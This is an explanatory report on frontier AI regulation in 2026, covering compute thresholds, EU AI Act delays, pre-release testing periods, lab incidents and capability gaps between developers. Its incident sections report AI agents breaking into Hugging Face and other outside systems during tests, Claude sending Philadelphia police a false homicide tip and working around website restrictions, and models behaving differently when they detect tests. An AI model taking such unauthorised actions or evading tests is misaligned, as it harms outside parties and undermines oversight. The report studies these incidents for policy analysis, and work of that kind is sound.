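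In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

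The disclosure is strong evidence that 10^26 no longer picks out the most capable models, but the word "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the threshold. The disclosure also doesn't show that the EU's 10^25 rule has failed, since a model just below 10^26 is still far above the EU's threshold. In the US, keeping one model below 10^26 doesn't necessarily exempt its developer from the law. CSIS notes that US bills often use the threshold to define which companies they cover, so a company may be covered because of a single very large model.

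Anthropic described the training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also said outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. Regulators who relied on public estimates could therefore have believed that their rule covered models it missed.

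Replacing compute with another single number may not solve the problem. Pachocki has suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This would account for more efficient training, but it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. That approach would probably stay useful for longer, but a regulator would have to run or check many more tests, which brings back the staffing problem.

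### Missing technical standards

The EU said it postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards were not ready. EU law sets duties in general terms and leaves the details to standards bodies. A company that follows the official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself how to show, for example, that its software for screening job applicants is accurate enough, without knowing whether the regulator will agree.

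Lawmakers delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, and the lack of finished standards is a plausible reason. The AI Office had a code of practice for general-purpose models by August 2025, and the Act's duties for those models began that month as planned.

The two parts also had different opponents, because the general-purpose rules fall mostly on American companies while the high-risk rules reach European manufacturers. AI Central reports that the postponement deal nearly collapsed in the spring of 2026 over industrial AI, on which Germany was pressing for concessions. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. European governments therefore had a reason to welcome the delay besides the late standards.

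### Lobbying and pre-emption

Spending totals are weak evidence of what lobbying achieved. A company's US federal lobbying report gives one quarterly total for all issues, with no breakdown by bill. Election filings show what a political committee raised and spent, but not whether the money changed a legislator's vote. Successive drafts of a bill are often more informative. New York's RAISE Act, for example, lost its outside evaluation requirement after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

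Industry pressure seems to have weakened these laws more than it delayed them, although the veto of SB 1047 delayed California's by about a year. Companies also want different things. OpenAI publicly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. Anthropic supported SB 53 and published a model framework to inform the debate over state bills. This is also lobbying, and CSIS counts the framework among the lightest of the nine it compares. A company can speed up a law by proposing a version it finds acceptable.

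Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could have caused a much longer delay. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state laws.

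The proposed federal moratorium did not stop states that were already working on AI bills. The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act while Congress was still debating the moratorium, and California and Illinois approved their own bills afterwards. The threat of losing federal money may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, but legislative records would not show this.

### Delay as a choice

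A government may also delay rules because it thinks they would do too much harm. The Trump administration's Action Plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues have yet to decide whether to tighten AI rules, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. They worry about the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries don't follow.

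Places that regulate AI may lose access to new models. Euronews (2026) reports that companies often blame EU rules when a product arrives late or not at all. The best data on how often this happens come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the main reason for each difference.

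Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 and 15 per cent. The delays rarely affected the best model available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans.

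The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Nine others had different main causes, such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data, and image, audio and live video features ran into more problems than text features. The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, so GovAI attributes the difference in outcomes to tougher EU enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, regulators could prevent some delays by explaining their rules sooner, without weakening them.

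GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Figueiredo (2026) reported this under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (the GDPR is the EU's data protection law). The headline is correct for the period studied but is little guide to the future, because the Act's general-purpose AI duties applied for only the last ten months of that period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

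The study has other limits. It has not been formally peer reviewed. Attributions based on public sources rely partly on what companies chose to say, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator. The count of releases gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model. If a company changed a model worldwide to satisfy EU law, the study would find no delay to count.

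GovAI found that delays in releasing models in Europe became less common over time, and no public release in the first five months of 2026 reached Europe late. Companies did restrict some of their most sensitive models, including Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security controls may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation. A European government that postpones AI rules to keep access to frontier models is therefore trying to prevent a loss of access that the AI Act has not yet visibly caused.

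### Telling the explanations apart

In June 2026, the US government issued a directive against Anthropic's models within three days of their release. Its staff had probably not grown much since the spring, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain its earlier delay. By June, officials had learned what Mythos could do and had become more willing to intervene, but the dates don't show which change led them to act faster.

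According to European Business Review, the UK had far more specialist staff than the EU but no frontier AI law for them to enforce. Technical capacity is therefore not enough to produce a law, although it may still determine how well a government enforces one.

Lobbying and deliberate choice are the causes of delay that are hardest to tell apart, because a minister who accepts an industry argument about costs acts the same way as one who reached that view independently. The reason for the AI Act's twelve-month gap between duties and enforcement is also unclear. Lawmakers may have wanted to ease the burden on companies or to give a new office time to hire.

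Thresholds are easier to check. If every frontier developer disclosed its training compute, as Anthropic has now partly done, anyone could count the leading models that a rule misses. The claim that late standards caused the postponement can also be tested before December 2027, when the first postponed high-risk duties apply. If the standards are ready by then and governments still ask for another delay, late standards were probably not the main reason for the postponement.

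## What outside testers and regulators see, and when

A new frontier model usually goes through training, use inside the company, outside testing and then release. If something goes wrong along the way, the developer may publish an incident report. Outsiders learn very different amounts at each step.

| Step | Outside testers | Regulators | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Almost nothing | What the developer volunteers or a law requires | Almost nothing |
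| Internal use | Access by special arrangement | What the developer volunteers or a law requires | Occasional risk reports |
| Outside testing | A test version, for days or weeks | Findings of any government institute taking part | Usually nothing yet |
| Release | The finished product | The finished product, and documents on request | The product and its system card |
| Incident | What the developer agrees to show | The developer's announcement, then answers to formal questions | The developer's announcement |

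A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. It is often the first public evidence that anyone outside the company tested the model.

### What testers receive

Outside testers include specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States. Developers decide how much access they get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to retrain it on the tester's own data. White-box access gives full access to the model. Testers often get only black-box access,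 which makes them more likely to miss an ability that the model doesn't show in ordinary use. Developers have a reason to refuse deeper access because it exposes more of what a competitor would want to steal.

Even black-box access varies. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, OpenAI let at least some GPT-5 testers switch off the safety filters or use a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Such access matters because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. METR had to take OpenAI's word on one point, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

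Developers also have a say in what testers publish. OpenAI's testers needed approval to publish their pre-release findings, and the company made the final decision on what went into the system card. Google DeepMind did not name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, paid them for their time, and had its own staff write the reports. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

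The law doesn't require most of these arrangements. Developers usually set the terms in private contracts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to soften their findings, though published reports can't show how often this happens.

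### How long testers get

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is a public list of actual testing times, drawn from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and Chen spot-checked it. The Future of Life Institute and Charnock and colleagues give matching figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other rows below rely on Chen's list alone. The last column converts each period into approximate working days.

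| Model and release | Tester | Documented period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less | 5 or fewer |
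| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

None of these periods reaches 20 working days, though GPT-5's came closest. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the 7 August launch. But it delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the launch.

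Two developers report longer periods. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its longest outside test of Gemini 2.5 Pro took between three and five weeks, and xAI said an outside test of Grok 4 took more than five weeks. The xAI test would exceed the standard and Google's might meet it. But neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't confirm the figures with them.

A shorter test doesn't necessarily breach the Code. The Code is not a law, its 20 days apply to "most" risks and methods, and several of the tests in the table predate it. Developers who sign it can also do without outside testers if they have already shown a model is comparably safe, or if they can't find a qualified tester after reasonable efforts.

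### Is testing time falling?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Chen's list seems at first to fit that report. According to the list, OpenAI recruited outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and outside testing of GPT-4o ran for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. On that reading, the three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 would mean that testing time had fallen very steeply.

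However, these figures measure different things, and neither is the time a single tester had with the model. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the start of recruitment, and the period for GPT-4o covers a whole programme with many participants.

Comparing the same tester at the same developer is more reliable. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about one week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. The UK institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week with both Opus models. The documented testing periods are short, but they don't establish that testing periods are getting shorter. There are too few cases to rule out a decline, and they may not be typical, because many developers never disclose how long their testers had.

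The best recent evidence of a decline comes from some testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They would know how long tests lasted even where no company has published the length. But Axios did not name them or say how many there were, and Chen's list can't confirm their account of the summer because it ends in April 2026. Developers could settle the question by listing the start and end dates of every outside test in their system cards.

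### What a short test misses

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model use its abilities fully, or repeat a failed run. A short test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore still informative, but one that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

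Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the model's release on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. Without that disclosure, a reader might have taken Apollo's involvement as a sign that the model had passed.

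The number of days can also greatly overstate how much testing was possible. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Larger tests also cost more to run.

Longer tests take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. A model may also change so much over 20 business days that testers assess a different version from the one the public gets. Extra time does little about models that behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that Chan told Axios is growing.

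### Models at work inside the company

Testing before release makes sense for risks that begin with release, such as criminals gaining access to a model and using it to plan an attack. But a model's own actions can cause harm earlier, because developers use new models on their own computers before the public sees them and test them by giving them difficult tasks and the tools to carry them out.

In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks while only certain customers had access. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 after the company had deployed it broadly to its own staff. Their findings could still have affected the release, but came too late to affect the decision to start using the model internally. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told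 the institute that their outside tests came before broad internal use.

Some models never reach the release check because the developer has no plan to release them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concludes that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Axios reports that some testers want outside testing to happen while a model is still in training. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

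Outsiders have had some access to models that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, on terms that let any company withdraw silently. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries depend on what the developer has noticed, and two incidents in July 2026 showed that developers can take a long time to notice a problem.

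### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

| Step | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July | 18 July |
| Developer notices | 19 July | More than two months later |
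| Developer tells those affected | 20 July | 7 October |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 9 October |
| Official response | California subpoena on 30 September, EU questions by 14 October | White House directive by 10 October |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model they ran on. Developers usually learn of an incident first, but here the victim did, and OpenAI had not yet looked for the information Hugging Face lacked.

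OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its technical report records a security alert on 27 June, after which the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they took a compromised system offline. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. Counting from the first alert, OpenAI took 22 days to recognise the problem. It then told Hugging Face within a day and the public a day after that.

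Testing before release could not have prevented the break-in. The model behind most of the activity was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, because the company wanted to measure the model's full abilities. A tester who examined only the customer version would have seen a more restrained model.

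A fuller account took another five weeks. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to publish its findings but had given no date. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on 26 August. For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises, about as long as testers typically had with a new model before its release.

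On 30 July, nine days after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests before deployment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The arrangement between developer and tester therefore helped to cause the harm, although outside testing is supposed to reduce risk.

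The police tip became public with a wider set of disclosures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted forms it should not have or worked around restrictions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and called the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, which makes that judgment harder for others to check.

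Philadelphia police had the tip from the first day but no way of knowing where it came from. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The date of the tip and the length of the delay come from news reports that Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, brings together. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic told the police. The whole delay was 81 days:

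at least 62 days for Anthropic to notice + at most 19 days to tell the police = 81 days

Requiring developers to report incidents within a day of discovering them would have removed less than a quarter of this delay. Better monitoring could have removed most of it. Mitchell reports that the tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, but a more convincing one might have.

Officials responded quickly once they knew. Police met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). IANS reported on 10 October that the disclosures had prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

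### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. His complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

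OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

In California's complaint against OpenAI, Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and withheld the full set of incidents it knew of (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The investigation still gave the state information the public didn't have. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says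 OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had disclosed 27 publicly.

Bonta also blames a culture that put growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. If he proves this in court, it would be evidence of haste but not necessarily of racing competitors.

The penalties Bonta seeks are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

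### The EU's inquiries

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, reported that the European Commission's AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. The office sent them formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. It is unclear whether they were separate from the first formal requests the office sent on 24 August, so the EU's delay after OpenAI's disclosure was either about five weeks or up to twelve.

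By early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations, which suggests it could not tell from what the companies had published.

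The AI Act's research exemption may cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests inside the companies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers contest the Act's reach. If the lawyers are right, the EU can fine a developer for poor risk management of a product but not for a break-in by a model it was still testing. A formal investigation would at least force a decision on whether the Act covers such break-ins.

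### Why incident counts rise

With so few incidents described in detail, it is tempting to rely on totals. Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 362 incident reports in 2025 and 233 in 2024, drawn from two major databases, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. That is an increase of 55 per cent, but an incident reaches a database only if someone notices it and reports it:

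reports = incidents × share noticed and reported

The count could have risen from 233 to 362 because there were more incidents, because a larger share was reported, or both. If there were 1,000 incidents in each year, the share that people noticed and reported would have risen from 23.3 to 36.2 per cent. If that share had instead stayed at 23.3 per cent, incidents would have risen from 1,000 to about 1,550. Some of the increase is probably due to better reporting, because more journalists now cover AI and more people know that the databases exist.

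If OpenAI reported more than 80 incidents to investigators and 27 to the public, the public saw about a third of them at most, and publishing the rest would have raised the count without any additional harm. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July followed a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and a company that had not done such a review would have had nothing to report. A low count may therefore mean that a developer is careful or that it doesn't check.

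The totals also don't account for how much people use AI. If use had doubled while incidents rose by 55 per cent, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22 per cent. And a count gives every entry the same weight, so an attack by hundreds of agents may add no more to the total than a single fake video.

The AI Index also cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of organisations that said their responsible-AI policies had reduced incidents rose by 8 percentage points. This is consistent with the rise in the databases, because the survey covers businesses that use AI, and incidents may fall at those businesses while rising worldwide. But organisations that have paid for such policies may also be inclined to say the policies work.

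The databases are a particularly poor guide to what happens at frontier developers. The harms people report most include harmful speech, deepfake impersonation and consumer fraud, all of which happen in public. The databases will miss a model's misbehaviour inside a company unless the company discloses it. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious for deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. If every developer used the same definition of an incident from year to year, a rise in logged incidents would be much better evidence that misbehaviour had increased, though it could still mean that companies had become better at noticing it.

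## How close the leading developers are to one another

A rival may tempt a developer to take less care, but only if the rival is close. Researchers usually express the gap as a lead in months, which they calculate from benchmark scores.

### Turning scores into months

The usual measure of how far a follower trails the leader is the time since the leader first passed the follower's current best score. For example, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index falls between those of two OpenAI models that had each set a record.

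| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |

The best American score was below Kimi K3's 157.33 on 5 February and above it on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was between 133 and 161 days (4.4 to 5.3 months) behind. A straight line between the two OpenAI scores from those dates crosses 157.33 on about 18 February, which gives a lag of 4.9 months.

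The alternative is to measure the gap against a fitted trend line. Epoch AI's line through the record-setting models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year and reaches Kimi K3's score of 157.33 around 10 February, so the model was 5.1 months behind the trend.

The two methods agree here, but the first method's estimates jump because releases are infrequent. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May, had the best Chinese score before Kimi K3, at 153.55. American models had passed that score on 11 December, so China was 5.2 months behind. With no better Chinese model for the next eight weeks, the measured gap grew by a day every day, reaching 7.1 months on 15 July. It fell to 4.4 months the next day, when Kimi K3 came out. Chinese developers had not made almost three months of progress overnight. Trend lines smooth out such jumps, but as the blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have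 Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, they also hide real changes of pace.

A backward-looking gap also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is now. If an American company had released a model with an ECI of 200 on 15 July, Kimi K3 would still have been 4.4 months behind. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, would reflect that lead, but it can only be forecast. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, had an ECI of about 161, and that the Chinese trend will reach that score in March 2027, a gap of 11 months (range about 9 to 14). The forecast used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points too low, so it probably overstates the gap somewhat.

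### How long a leader stays ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

These figures describe models rather than companies. In eight of the 17 changes of leader in the September data, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held first place from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four successive models. Between September 2024 and June 2026 it lost the lead only twice, both times to Google, for about six weeks in total.

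OpenAI's lead during that run is harder to measure. On the day before Google ended it, the best model from any rival was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 146.93. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.06 seven months earlier, so OpenAI was seven months ahead if a difference of 0.13 points counts. If the two scores are treated as equal, the lead is counted from the release of GPT-5 and was a little over three months. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal when it compares countries, which seems sensible given the error ranges.

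Applying that rule to each developer's best model on 1 September 2026 gives the following picture.

| Developer | Best model | ECI (90% interval) | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | Level |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.9 |
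| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were about six months ahead of six closely grouped developers. Google's position may be misleading because its entry comes from the smaller, cheaper Flash line, and its latest Pro model in the data dates from February.

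The top two developers remain close on newer models. In September, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs an index of model performance, gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the order further down depends heavily on the choice of tests.

### How often developers release models

Epoch AI's release dates also show how quickly each developer replaces its main models.

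| Series | Releases | Median interval | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 (August 2025 to July 2026) | 7 | 53 days | 28 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 to Opus 5, with Fable 5 (May 2025 to July 2026) | 8 | 70 days | 12 days | 111 days |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 to K3 (July 2025 to July 2026) | 6 | 82 days | 34 days | 117 days |

The counts depend on which models are included. Leaving out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, would merge two of OpenAI's intervals into a single 84-day interval.

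The median stay at the top of the index is seven weeks, nearly the same as OpenAI's median interval between releases, probably because frequent releases shorten leads. A company that divides a year's progress into six releases will have shorter leads than one that divides it into two, even if its rivals are no closer. Progress has also sped up, from 6 points a year before reasoning models to 14 since. Short leads therefore reflect faster progress and smaller steps as well as closer competition, and the median doesn't show how much each contributes.

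### The United States and China

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, but several have since. Measured the same way, the gap was 4.4 months when Kimi K3 came out and 5.9 months on 1 September, both below the average but within the earlier range.

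Uncertainty about Kimi K3's score affects the estimated lag more than the choice of method does. The model would have been 7.1 months behind at release if its score were at the bottom of the 90 per cent interval, and 2.8 months behind if it were at the top. This range is rough because it does not include uncertainty in the American scores.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found a longer gap in its own tests. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. V4 Pro trailed by most on tests that developers could not have prepared for. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

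CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so its result is worth checking against others. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5. Epoch AI's index also scores the two models almost equally, at 149.2 and 150. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap of about six months between that Chinese model and its American equivalent, GPT-5.2.

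The gap looks much smaller on other tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. Using Artificial Analysis' index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of that index's weight, so Kimi K3 may be very good at this kind of work but still five months behind overall.

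### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index behind the best closed ones. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month average lag of open-weight models depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher central score.

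Kimi K3 is both an open-weight model and the best Chinese model, so the open-weight and Chinese gaps were both 5.9 months on 1 September. This is close to the stricter six-month average and does not suggest that open-weight models are catching up. The two gaps can differ, because the best Chinese model is not always open-weight. The previous Chinese leader, Qwen3.7-Max, was available only through Alibaba's own service.

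The gap between open and closed models matters most for hacking, where it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this gap in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

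In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind, which is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

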